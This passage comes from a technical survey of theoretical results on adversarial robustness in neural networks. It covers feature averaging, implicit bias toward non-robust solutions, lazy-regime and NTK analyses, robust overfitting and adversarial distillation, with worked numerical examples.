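Giving each cluster its own neuron helps little by itself, because an attacker can still slightly activate all 50 neurons of the wrong class. The network also needs a way to suppress small responses, such as a threshold. Li and Li's patch network was vulnerable in the same way to false copies of a feature spread over many patches.

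### Why a large margin doesn't mean robustness

The first proofs of this kind of fragility didn't follow training step by step. They used a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies its whole training set correctly, gradient flow on the logistic loss moves the weights towards a particular direction. That direction is a stationary point, called a KKT point, of the following problem:

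minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

For a linear classifier, solving this problem maximizes the distance between the training points and the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example where this fails for a two-layer network. The data are d orthogonal points of length √d, half in each class. The paper compares two networks, each with one neuron per data point and an output of exactly +1 or −1 at every data point.

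In the robust network, each neuron has a negative bias, so it stays inactive at every point but its own. Flipping a prediction takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is 50 for d = 10,000. The second network has no biases and smaller weights. A perturbation of length 2√2, about 2.8, changes its output from +1 to −1 in any dimension. The minimization favours the second network because biases add a lot to the quantity being minimized. When each neuron is rescaled to make its squared weights as small as possible, the robust network's total is about 100 times the second network's for d = 10,000.

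Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile when the training data are nearly orthogonal. For m points of length √d, with a fixed share in each class, an attack of order √(d/m) flips the prediction at every training point. The result holds for any network width, but m can be at most about d/(3p), where p is the largest inner product between two training points. For random points, this allows only √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In their experiments, the same attack direction also worked with as many as d^1.5 examples, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

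*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the result to fresh inputs and larger training sets by using clustered data. The k cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. Every KKT point then has low clean test error, but if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost every fresh input. A network with only k neurons can withstand perturbations of length √d/8, so, unlike in the 2022 grid construction, the fragility isn't due to a lack of capacity.

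The attack is a multiple of Σ yⱼμⱼ, the same signed sum as above. It is the same for every input, up to sign, and for every network that gradient flow might reach, so it transfers between networks. But the conditions are strict. With exactly orthogonal centres and ten clusters, the stated inequality requires about 50 million dimensions when σ = 1, and about 3,400 when σ = 1/√d.

### How ReLU neurons come to average the centres

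These results describe the limit of infinitely long training, which gradient descent may approach very slowly. Li and colleagues instead analyse gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They use exactly orthogonal centres of length √d, noise with σ = 1, and a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. The starting weights and the learning rate are very small.

Their Theorem 4.5 states that, with high probability, every neuron of the positive class ends up close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class. Clean test error is near zero, but robust test error is near one at a perturbation radius of order √(d/k).

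The averaging comes from the constant slope of the ReLU. At each step, a neuron's coefficient on the centre of its class's cluster j grows by

(η/(nm)) · Σ |ℓ′ᵢ| · ‖μⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the training points in cluster j that activate the neuron. Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of neurons per class and ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at example i. How well the neuron already matches μⱼ doesn't enter the formula, so no cluster gains from an early lead. Li and colleagues show that the network's outputs at all training points stay balanced, which keeps the loss slopes similar. The coefficients then grow at nearly the same rate. In Li and Li's patch network, by contrast, the cubic activation turned a small lead into near-total dominance.

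The theorem requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, but averaging also appeared in simulations with k = 10 and d = 3,072. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples didn't prevent it. However, Li and colleagues found that averaging required small learning rates and small starting weights, so the result may not apply to networks trained with ordinary settings.

Correlation between features can make averaging more stable. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, 2025) proves that, in a related regression problem, the averaged solution is a saddle point when the features are nearly orthogonal but becomes a minimum once their correlation passes a sharp threshold. Clusters that represent different dog breeds, for example, are presumably positively correlated rather than orthogonal.

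### Finer labels as a remedy

If averaging causes the fragility, labels that separate the clusters should reduce it. Li and colleagues prove that they do for a network with k outputs trained on the cluster labels instead of the two class labels. The network predicts the class whose clusters have the larger total softmax probability. By their Theorem 4.7, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier has near-zero robust test error at a radius of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant. The softmax replaces the threshold because it gives nearly all the probability to the largest output.

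Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a k-output network whose neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Its training loss and clean test error are near zero, but it is as fragile as the averaging network, up to a constant. The remedy therefore depends on gradient descent reaching the separated solution, which the theorem shows it does.

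On real images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels were more robust than networks trained with two. All were ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch. The two-label task was to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five on CIFAR-10. Every network was tested on the two-label task, using PGD attacks of increasing ℓ2 radius.

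The test doesn't fully match the theorem, because it combined the ten outputs by adding the raw scores in each group, without a softmax. On noiseless clusters, perfectly separated ReLU neurons combined this way withstand only R/√6 (0.41R), compared with 0.32R for averaging and the best possible 0.71R. The comparison may understate what finer labels can achieve. But ten labels also give the network more information about each image, which could improve robustness without any change in averaging.

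In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues examined the weights directly. They retrained only the last two layers of a ResNet18 and took the mean internal representation of each of the ten classes as its centre. When the classes were grouped under two labels, the new neurons aligned about equally with all five centres in their group, whereas with ten labels each neuron aligned mainly with the centre of its own class. Since the network had already trained on CIFAR-10, its representation probably separated the ten classes beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that the final layers average existing features, but not that a network learning from pixels would form and average those features itself.

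### A different activation also prevents averaging

Given the ReLU's role, another remedy is to replace it, which needs no extra labels. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a polynomial ReLU instead. For an input of length 1, its output is the ordinary ReLU output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the filter. A filter along the average of 50 orthogonal centres has a cosine of only 1/√50 with each of them. With p = 3, its response to each centre is therefore one fiftieth of the ordinary ReLU's, while a filter along a single centre keeps its full response to that centre.

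They conjectured that an ordinary ReLU network learns the average and that a network with p ≥ 3 learns the individual centres. Li and colleagues later proved the first part in their setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the second part for p > 2, assuming squared loss, small starting weights and tight clusters. Without adversarial examples, gradient flow reaches a classifier that withstands perturbations of size almost R/√2. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer network with p = 3 came close to this limit, but an ordinary ReLU network and a four-layer one did not.

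In Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments, larger values of p also gave more robust networks on real images. The tasks were to tell odd from even MNIST digits and to sort Caltech256 photographs into ten artificial classes. But the MNIST neurons didn't learn individual digits, and robustness also improved on the ordinary ten-digit task, so the gain is weak evidence for averaging. It also fits the two-feature account, in which a higher activation exponent favours the strong feature.

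### Directions in which the weights never train

A network can be fragile even in directions that contain no feature. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study training inputs that are zero in ℓ of the d input directions. Because the inputs are zero there, the gradient never moves the weights in those directions from their random starting values.

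An attacker can use these leftover weights. At any input in the data subspace, the gradient of the output along the empty directions has a length of at least

√(½ · (share of neurons active) · ℓ/d).

With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions empty, that is about 0.47 in any dimension. Melamed and colleagues also prove that one direction can flip every prediction, but only if ℓ is at least about 32 times the number of neurons multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, this condition limits the network to fewer than ten neurons.

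Starting with smaller weights fixes the problem, as does shrinking all weights during training with an L2 penalty. In experiments on MNIST images compressed to 32 dimensions, reducing the first layer's starting weights made the network harder to attack through the empty directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. The mechanism therefore differs from feature averaging, which occurs when the starting weights are small.

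### Telling the accounts apart

The two-feature and averaging accounts both explain why attacks transfer between networks, but they differ on how long an attack must be in the ℓ2 norm. In Li and Li's example with fifteen weak patches, the shortest attack on a linear network along the weak feature has length 2.7, more than half the length of the noiseless input. Under the averaging account, an attack can be much shorter when k is large.

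Real attacks are short by this measure. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 permits a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, compared with about 28 for a uniform mid-grey image. Perturbations within this radius are enough to reduce a standardly trained network's accuracy to zero. A network that averages over about 250 orthogonal clusters would be equally fragile relative to the length of its input. This favours the averaging explanation over the two-feature data model as specified, though a version of that model with shorter weak features might also fit.

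Another test is whether finer labels improve robustness. They don't in the two-feature model, where Theorem 4.3 already gives every class its own label and the network is still fragile. Under averaging, the radius a network withstands should fall roughly as 1/√k as more clusters share a label. Testing this relationship would require merging classes in several steps rather than only comparing two labels with ten. Ten labels are not enough on CIFAR-10, since the standard model in the earlier table used all ten and had no robust accuracy. Averaging could still occur among subgroups within each class, but then even finer labels should keep improving robustness.

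Standard training on the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from robust features gave a fairly robust network. This favours the two-feature account, because in the cluster model the network averages the robust features themselves, so keeping only those features shouldn't make it more robust. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because rebuilding the images may have had an effect similar to removing the averaged pattern. Shifting each cluster by only R/√k can remove that pattern by making the signed sum of the centres zero.

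The accounts also predict different changes under adversarial training. In the two-feature model, the network stops relying on the weak pattern and learns another one. Under averaging, the network should keep the same patterns but detect them separately. This should happen only when the training radius exceeds about R/√k, because the averaged solution already withstands smaller attacks. Li and colleagues tested this in a simulation with k = 10 and d = 3,072, where averaging withstands attacks of radius up to about 17.5 and no classifier can withstand more than about 39. Training with PGD at radius 40 gave the best robustness, and the neurons partly separated the centres. The separation was weaker and the network slightly less robust than with finer labels. They have no theorem for adversarial training on these data.

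## What analyses near initialization can and cannot explain

The theorems on standard and adversarial training covered so far apply to networks whose weights move far enough to line up with features of the data. Such movement is hard to analyse, and most of the proofs cover at most two layers. An older line of work studies very wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. In this lazy regime, theorists can prove that adversarial training fits its training set, and sometimes write down a formula for the trained network. But training can then only reweight the features that the random starting weights provide.

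### A network that is linear in its weights

For small changes in the weights, a first-order expansion around the starting weights w₀ gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is still a curved function of the input x, but it is linear in w. Training it amounts to linear regression on the entries of ∇f(x; w₀), one feature per weight.

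The wider the network, the less each neuron's weights need to move to change the output by a given amount. Take a two-layer network with output (1/√m) Σ aₛσ(wₛ·x), where m is the number of neurons, each aₛ is +1 or −1, and the entries of wₛ start as standard Gaussians. On inputs of length 1, moving every wₛ by C/√m changes each neuron's contribution by at most C/m, but together the m neurons can change the output by C. With a million neurons, 784 input dimensions and C = 10, each weight vector starts with length about 28 and moves by 0.01, while the output can change by 10.

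The features affect training only through their inner products, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀). This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). As Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, explain, it stays constant during standard training in the limit of infinite width, and the squared loss then gives an exact solution. If the network's output starts at zero, its average output after training time t is

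f_t(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (I − e^(−K(X, X)·t)) · Y,

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. Along an eigenvector of K(X, X) with eigenvalue λ, the remaining error shrinks as e^(−λt). At t = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while a pattern with λ = 0.01 still has 95%.

### Convergence on the training set

Linearity in the weights also simplifies the outer minimization in the min-max problem. For any fixed set of perturbed inputs, a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the weights. Adversarial training then becomes a repeated game in which the attack perturbs the inputs and the network takes one gradient step. Online learning theory guarantees that the network's average loss over many rounds is at most slightly above that of any fixed weights near initialization on the same perturbed inputs. The loss of those fixed weights is never higher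 than their worst-case robust loss. So the network's average loss during adversarial training is at most slightly above the lowest robust loss available near initialization, even if the attack is a heuristic such as PGD.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves this for deep ReLU networks, with an extra step that pulls the weights back whenever they move too far from initialization. The proof for two-layer networks with a smooth activation doesn't need that step. But the guarantee is only useful if some network near initialization has a low robust loss. The paper mostly assumes that such a network exists, by supposing that the kernel can express a function close to the right label throughout the ball around every training input. In the one case where the paper works out the width without this assumption, the width is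 exponential in the input dimension.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential for two-layer ReLU networks when the training inputs are well separated. They show that a network near initialization can imitate the function

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · q(⟨xᵢ, x⟩),

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near any other training input. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and training inputs are at least s apart. A perturbed copy of xᵢ then has an inner product of at least 1 − ε²/2 with xᵢ, and at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2 with any other training input. The polynomial has to drop from 1 to 0 within the gap between these values, which is s(s − 2ε)/2.

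The required width is polynomial in d and in (N/τ)^(1/γ), where N is the number of training examples, τ is the target loss and γ = s(s − 2ε). For random inputs in this setting, s is about 1.22, so a radius of ε = 0.05 gives γ ≈ 1.38 and an exponent 1/γ below 1. But with s = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.03 and the exponent is about 33, so the polynomial bound can still require a network too wide to build.

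Both results concern only the loss on the training set under the attack used in training, so they imply nothing about fresh inputs. The function f*, for example, stores a label around each training point, much like Li and Li's construction with balls, so it can have almost no robust training loss and still be useless elsewhere. Adversarial training need not end at f*, but a network that memorizes and one that generalizes could both meet the theorems' guarantees.

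### Fragility inherited from the random start

The best-known result about the lazy regime on fresh inputs is negative. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies the two-layer ReLU network above on inputs of length 1. Its Theorem 3.1 covers every network whose weight vectors have each moved at most C₀/√m from their starting values, for a constant C₀. With high probability, a single gradient step of length O(1/√d) on the input flips the network's prediction, so the robust test error is at least 0.9 for any data distribution on the unit sphere. The result holds for any training method that keeps the weights this close to their starting values, including adversarial training.

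The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient. A random linear function w·x, with standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, typically has a value of about 1 but a gradient of length √d. A step of about 1/√d against the gradient is enough to cancel the value. The random ReLU network behaves the same way. Moving each weight vector by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀ and switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off, so the gradient's length is still at least √d/4. Wang and colleagues also show that the gradient hardly changes along such a short step.

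The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If both constants are 1, no width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about 3 million. The experiments are more informative at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST images resized to between d = 25 and d = 784 pixels. The size of the smallest successful perturbation fell roughly as 1/√d. They then used PGD adversarial training on a network with m = 1,000 neurons, and after every step moved the weights back to within 10/√m of their starting values. Robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d.

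At d = 784 and a radius of 0.2, networks became completely robust to PGD once their weights could move by more than about 25/√m. This doesn't show that the networks had to learn new features, although Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. With m = 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is about 0.8, less than 3% of the length of a weight vector. The theorem allows any constant C₀, including 25, though a larger C₀ requires a larger attack.

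A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that the fragility comes from the random starting function rather than the fixed kernel. Suppose the two classes sit at v and −v, for some unit vector v, and training moves every weight vector by aₛ·C·v/√m. About half the neurons are active, so this adds (C/2)·⟨v, x⟩ to the output, which is 5 at x = v with C = 10. The random starting function contributes only about 0.7 to the output, but its gradient has length √(d/2), or about 20 for d = 784. An attacker can therefore flip the prediction with a perturbation of about 5/20 = 0.25, or 7/√d, which is not far from the 5/√d measured on MNIST.

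Gao and colleagues instead initialize their two-layer network with pairs of neurons that have the same weights and opposite output signs, so the starting function and its gradient are both exactly zero. The same small movement now leaves only (C/2)·⟨v, x⟩, and a wide enough network withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own theorem may contradict the assumption that a robust classifier exists near initialization, and that the differences between the two set-ups may not matter. In this example, however, the pairing determines whether the small movement produces a robust classifier. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the network so that its starting output shrinks as m^(−1/3).

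In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) support this reading by comparing linearized networks with and without the function at initialization. They find that a badly scaled random initialization makes the trained network less robust. They study regression on a quadratic target xᵀBx + b with unlimited Gaussian data, and measure fragility by the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the input, relative to the same average for the target.

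The trade-off also appears when the weights move freely. For a fully trained network with quadratic activations, the fragility equals the share of the squared eigenvalues of B that the m neurons can capture, and the test error equals the share they miss. If all eigenvalues are equal and m is half of d, both are 0.5. With m = d, the network matches the target exactly and is therefore as sensitive to its input as the target is. A constant function is perfectly robust by this measure, so the trade-off arises partly because a network must vary to fit a varying target.

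A model with a fixed kernel can even be robust. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) define a model's sensitivity as the length of a fresh input times the length of the output's gradient at that input. They study standard training to an exact fit, starting from an output of zero. If only the output layer trains, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6) for a broad class of activations, however wide the network. In the NTK model with an even activation (σ(−z) = σ(z)), the sensitivity is of order √(Nd/p), where p is the number of parameters, so it stays bounded once p reaches about N·d. ReLU isn't even, so the NTK result doesn't cover the networks that Wang and colleagues studied.

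### What a fixed kernel can't ignore

For some data, the kernel itself prevents robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li study feature purification on dictionary data, where the d dictionary vectors are orthogonal and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of an input's coefficients. Their adversarially trained ReLU network withstands perturbations of a radius at which no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or NTK of that same network can achieve meaningful robust accuracy, whichever algorithm trains it. All three kinds of model can still classify clean inputs well.

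The intuition is that these simpler models can't set small signals to zero. Suppose d = 10,000 and about 64 coefficients are nonzero, each at least 0.125 in size. A linear classifier with weights of ±1 typically gives a score of about 1. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 coefficients by 0.0001 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 1, using a perturbation of length 0.01. A neuron that ignores any coefficient below 0.06 wouldn't respond to this attack.

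A ReLU network can build such neurons by turning its weights towards individual dictionary vectors. But in the lazy regime, the random starting weights largely determine which inputs activate each neuron, and a random weight vector mixes all the dictionary vectors. A threshold is needed here, as it was for false copies of a feature in the patch model and for the cluster centres, but in this case Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the kernel can't provide one.

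### Robust overfitting with a fixed kernel

The lazy regime does better at explaining why robustness can fall late in training. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derive a formula for adversarial training in fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit of infinite width. Instead of limiting the perturbation to a radius, they let the attack follow the gradient of the loss for a set time S. With squared loss, the attack pushes the output away from the label at a rate proportional to the current error. In the linearized network, this multiplies the error on training example i by

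gᵢ = exp(kᵢ · ηᵢ · S),

where kᵢ is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the input at the start of training, and ηᵢ is the attack's step rate. The trained network then follows the earlier formula for standard training, except that each example has its own clock, which runs gᵢ times as fast.

Suppose two training examples don't interact, both have a kernel value of 1, and their factors are 1 and 3. At t = 1, the remaining errors are 37% and 5%, whereas standard training would leave 37% on both. By t = 10, both errors are below 0.01%, and the difference in learning rates between the examples no longer matters. In the limit, adversarial training produces exactly the same function as standard training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping would help because it ends training while the different rates still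 affect the learned function.

The result requires small perturbations, squared loss and a smooth activation. It also depends on a weakness of the attack. The attack's gradient is a multiple of the remaining error, so once the network fits a clean training input exactly, the attack doesn't move that input, however steep the function is nearby. PGD with a random start would still find the slope. The predicted end point is a network identical to a standardly trained one, which should be fragile on its training images too. But in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

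Fu and Wang also turned the formula into a training method, Adv-NTK, which keeps the infinite-width kernel and adjusts the clocks directly to resist PGD attacks on held-out images. The table gives robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with 12,000 training images.

| Network | Adversarial training, finite width | Standard training, infinite width | Adv-NTK, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
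| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

A fixed kernel can therefore provide some robustness on real images when each training example has a suitable effective training time. The comparison with finite networks overstates the kernel's advantage, because the networks at depth 10 scored exactly 10%, which is chance for ten classes, and probably failed to train. All these accuracies are far below the 50% or more that larger convolutional networks reach with the full training set.

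Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, analyze a stronger attack and get a different solution. They choose the function f that minimizes the average of the worst squared error within distance ε of each training input, plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the kernel's own norm. Even when f fits a training input xᵢ exactly, a slope there adds about ε²·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² to the worst squared error around that input. If λ and ε² are both close to zero and λ is much smaller than ε², the solution fits every training label and has almost no slope at any training input.

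A function that is flat at every training input must be steeper between them. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. A straight line fits them with a slope of 1. The simplest polynomial that fits them and is flat at both ends is 3x² − 2x³, which reaches a slope of 1.5 halfway. In the cases that Zhang and Li analyse, adversarial training without enough regularization gives a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger clean test error than ordinary kernel regression. With a well-chosen penalty, both are smaller than in ordinary kernel regression.

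This account fits Li and Li's measurements on CIFAR-10, where the loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images as training went on. It fits less well with clean accuracy in Rice and colleagues' runs, which rose slightly during robust overfitting. Zhang and Li's theorems also don't bound the robust test error itself.

Label noise provides another route to fragility, without any adversarial training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, consider regression on noisy labels with a wide ReLU network and standard training. They measure adversarial risk as the average, over fresh inputs, of the largest squared error within distance ε. If training stops at the right time and the target is smooth enough, then for d ≥ 2 the risk is at most of order

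N^(−2s/(2s+d)) + ε²,

where s is the smoothness of the target. No method can improve on this rate over that class of targets. So stopping early is enough for the best possible robustness in this setting, even though training never includes an attack.

If training continues until the network fits every label exactly, the risk is at least of order log(N·ε^d), which grows without limit if the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach does. This happens because an attacker can move a new input onto whichever nearby training input has the noisiest label, and the network reproduces that noise. With 1,000 training inputs in reach, the largest noise is typically more than three standard deviations. Hou and colleagues also prove that the risk diverges after a finite training time, of order N^(1+6/d).

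They then add a very narrow spike to the kernel, following earlier work on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on fresh inputs. With this kernel, the clean error goes to zero as the training set grows, but the adversarial risk still diverges. This resembles CGRO, except that the noise here is in the labels, whereas Li and Li's network memorizes noise in the inputs. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes a related argument for two-layer NTK networks, but Hou and colleagues say its assumptions effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model.

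The mechanism probably matters little for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius. It needs many training inputs close to a typical new input, and the results hold for a fixed dimension as the training set grows. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are almost seven times that radius apart, so an attacker will rarely find a misleading training image within the radius.

### Whether the kernel stays fixed in practice

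In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during adversarial training, and faster than in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel from the network's current weights at successive points in training. Under adversarial training, the kernel acquired new robust features and gave much more weight to robust features relative to non-robust ones. It then stabilized much earlier than in standard training. Fu and Wang report that experiments by Loo and colleagues (2022) also found that the kernel quickly converges to one that encodes robust features.

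These measurements show that the initial kernel cannot fully describe adversarial training. They are consistent with a two-stage description, in which the weights first move far enough to produce a new kernel and the network then trains almost linearly on it. Robust overfitting happens late, so Zhang and Li's account might apply to the second stage, with the learned kernel replacing the initial one. No one has proved this for a realistic network. The learning rate also often drops just before robust test accuracy declines, and that drop could make the weights move enough to change the kernel again.

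Attacks can transfer between networks even when training barely changes their weights. Tsilivis and Kempe calculated perturbations from the kernel and the training data alone, and these also fooled wide two-layer networks trained in the lazy regime. Since the infinite-width kernel depends only on the architecture, two such networks with different random initializations are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

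A shift from weak to strong features doesn't always require the features themselves to change either. In the linear example with a hundred weak coordinates, an attack of radius 0.2 can reverse every weak coordinate, so adversarial training drives the weights on those coordinates towards zero and keeps the strong coordinate. A kernel model can do the same if its features already separate the two kinds of pattern. Reweighting may not be enough on real images. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the robust features of a standard kernel, used alone, did not give a robust classifier.

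Winner-takes-all learning depends on the weights moving away from their initial values. In Li and Li's example with fifteen weak patches, the robust alignment A is only 0.052 when the non-robust alignment B reaches 1. If the slopes of the activation stayed at their starting values, A and B would grow at constant rates in the ratio 8 to 15, and A would be about 0.54 when B reached 1.

The order in which a network learns features may also differ. In the kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe computed for CIFAR-10 images, the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so a lazy network would learn them first and the non-robust ones later. In Li and Li's model, the order is reversed.

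## When adversarial training generalizes and when it memorizes

Li and Li proved in 2024 that adversarial training on patch data leads to a robust test error near zero, and in 2025 that on similar data it leads to a robust test error of at least about one half. The two theorems make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other.

| | 2024 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few strong patches and many weak ones, with noise in every patch | One signal patch, with only noise in the others |
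| Radius ε | Slightly above the weak feature's strength, far below the strong feature's strength α | Just below the signal strength α |
| Signal left after the attack | Most of α | About α/√d |
| Training attack | One gradient step, on all patches | Exact maximum, but only along the signal |
| Loss | Attacked inputs only | Clean and attacked inputs |
| Training examples, N | Polynomial in d | Polynomial in d |
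| Robust test error | Near 0 | At least about ½ |

The two results differ mainly in how much of the signal remains after the attack. Sample size doesn't distinguish them, because neither theorem specifies the exponent of the polynomial.

A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much this matters. In the 2025 setting with a cubic activation, memorizing the noise takes about N·SNR³ times as long as learning the signal from clean inputs. If the network trained only on attacked inputs, this factor would shrink to about

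N · SNR³ · (1 − ε/α)³,

where the SNR is still the one before the attack. If this factor is well above 1, the network learns the signal first and little gradient is left for memorizing noise. If it is well below 1, the noise comes first. The table gives the radius at which the factor equals 1.

| Training examples, N | SNR | Changeover radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | None: the noise comes first at every radius |
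| 100 | 1 | 0.78α |
| 100 | 10 | 0.98α |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.73α |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.97α |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.997α |

With 100 examples, an SNR of 10 and d = 10,000, the 2025 theorem's radius is above the changeover. The 2024 theorem's radius is far below α, so the model has ample time to learn the signal before it memorizes the examples. Including clean inputs in the loss would help the model learn the signal earlier and shift these values somewhat, but the two theorems are compatible either way.

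### A few examples the network cannot learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung prove that a few unusual training examples can cause memorization even when the attack radius is too small to remove almost all of the signal.

Lee and Chung's data have the same form as in the 2025 theorem, but with two equally strong robust features, u and v. Most training examples have α·y·u in their signal patch, and the rest have α·y·v. The network, which they call the student, can't respond to v because they keep every filter's component along v at zero throughout training. They call the examples with v "unlearnable".

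The loss uses only attacked inputs, and the training attack can again change only the signal patch. The attack radius lies between σₙ (the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate) and α. The signal must also be strong enough that N·SNR³ is at least about 1, as in the calculation above without the attack.

Their Theorem 4.7 covers two cases. In both, the student learns u.

- If the training set has no unlearnable examples, the student's responses to noise stay near their small starting values, and robust test error is near zero.
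- If it has a few, the student memorizes the noise of at least one of them, and robust test error is at least about one half.

"A few" means more than some constant but at most of order log d, so these examples can be a tiny share of the training set when N is large. The student fails on the test inputs even though they all contain u, the feature it has learned. It could classify them robustly if it had not memorized anything.

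The student memorizes noise because unlearnable examples keep producing a gradient after it has learned u. By then, its loss on the learnable examples has fallen, so they contribute little to the updates and wouldn't cause memorization on their own. On an unlearnable example, the student's output is still close to zero, so it gives the correct label a probability of about one half. Training keeps adjusting the filters to raise that probability. They can't move along v, so they move along the example's noise until the noise alone produces the right label.

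The theorem assumes that the student can't use v. A two-layer network of any width could represent v with a single filter. The theorem shows what happens if a network can't use some robust feature, but it doesn't explain why a real network would have this limitation.

### How one memorized example makes new inputs vulnerable

The attack in the 2025 theorem leaves so little signal that the noise in a new input outweighs it. Much of the signal can survive the attack in Lee and Chung's theorem, but the attacker can use the memorized noise as a false signal.

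The following estimate is not in the paper. Suppose a filter has memorized a noise patch ξ, and its response to ξ is 1. The filter is then roughly ξ/‖ξ‖², where ‖ξ‖² is about σₙ²d. An attacker can shift each coordinate of a new input's noise patch by ε, matching the sign of the same coordinate of ξ, which raises the filter's response by about 0.8·ε/σₙ. With ε = 3σₙ, the response is about 2.4 and its cube is about 14, while the learned signal contributes about 1 on the same scale. Reversing the signs pushes the prediction the other way, so the attacker can target either label.

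Lee and Chung measure robust test error with a stronger attack than the one used in training. The test attack can perturb every patch, but the training attack can't perturb the noise. If it could, it would lower the memorized response from 1 to 1 − 0.8·ε/σₙ, which is negative once ε exceeds 1.25σₙ. The student then couldn't robustly fit an unlearnable example through this noise. PGD on real images changes every pixel, and large networks still reach robust training accuracies above 99%. Whatever they memorize must therefore withstand the attack, unlike the noise in this example.

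The theorem's positive half also needs a narrower range of radii than σₙ < ε < α, because an attacker can put false copies of u into the noise patches. A cubic filter along u withstands this attack only if (α − ε)³ > (P − 1)·ε³, where P is the number of patches, so ε must be below 0.5α for two patches and below about 0.29α for sixteen.

### Why an uncertain teacher helps

Adversarial distillation is a form of adversarial training in which a student network learns from a robust teacher network. On each perturbed input, the student is trained to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of the hard label. A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

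Lee and Chung explain this with the same leftover gradient. If the student gives the correct label probability s and the teacher gives it probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's output is s − p. On an unlearnable example, s is about 0.5. A teacher with p close to 1 therefore produces a gradient near −0.5, almost the same as a hard label does. With p = 0.8 the gradient is about −0.3, and with p = 0.5 it is about 0.

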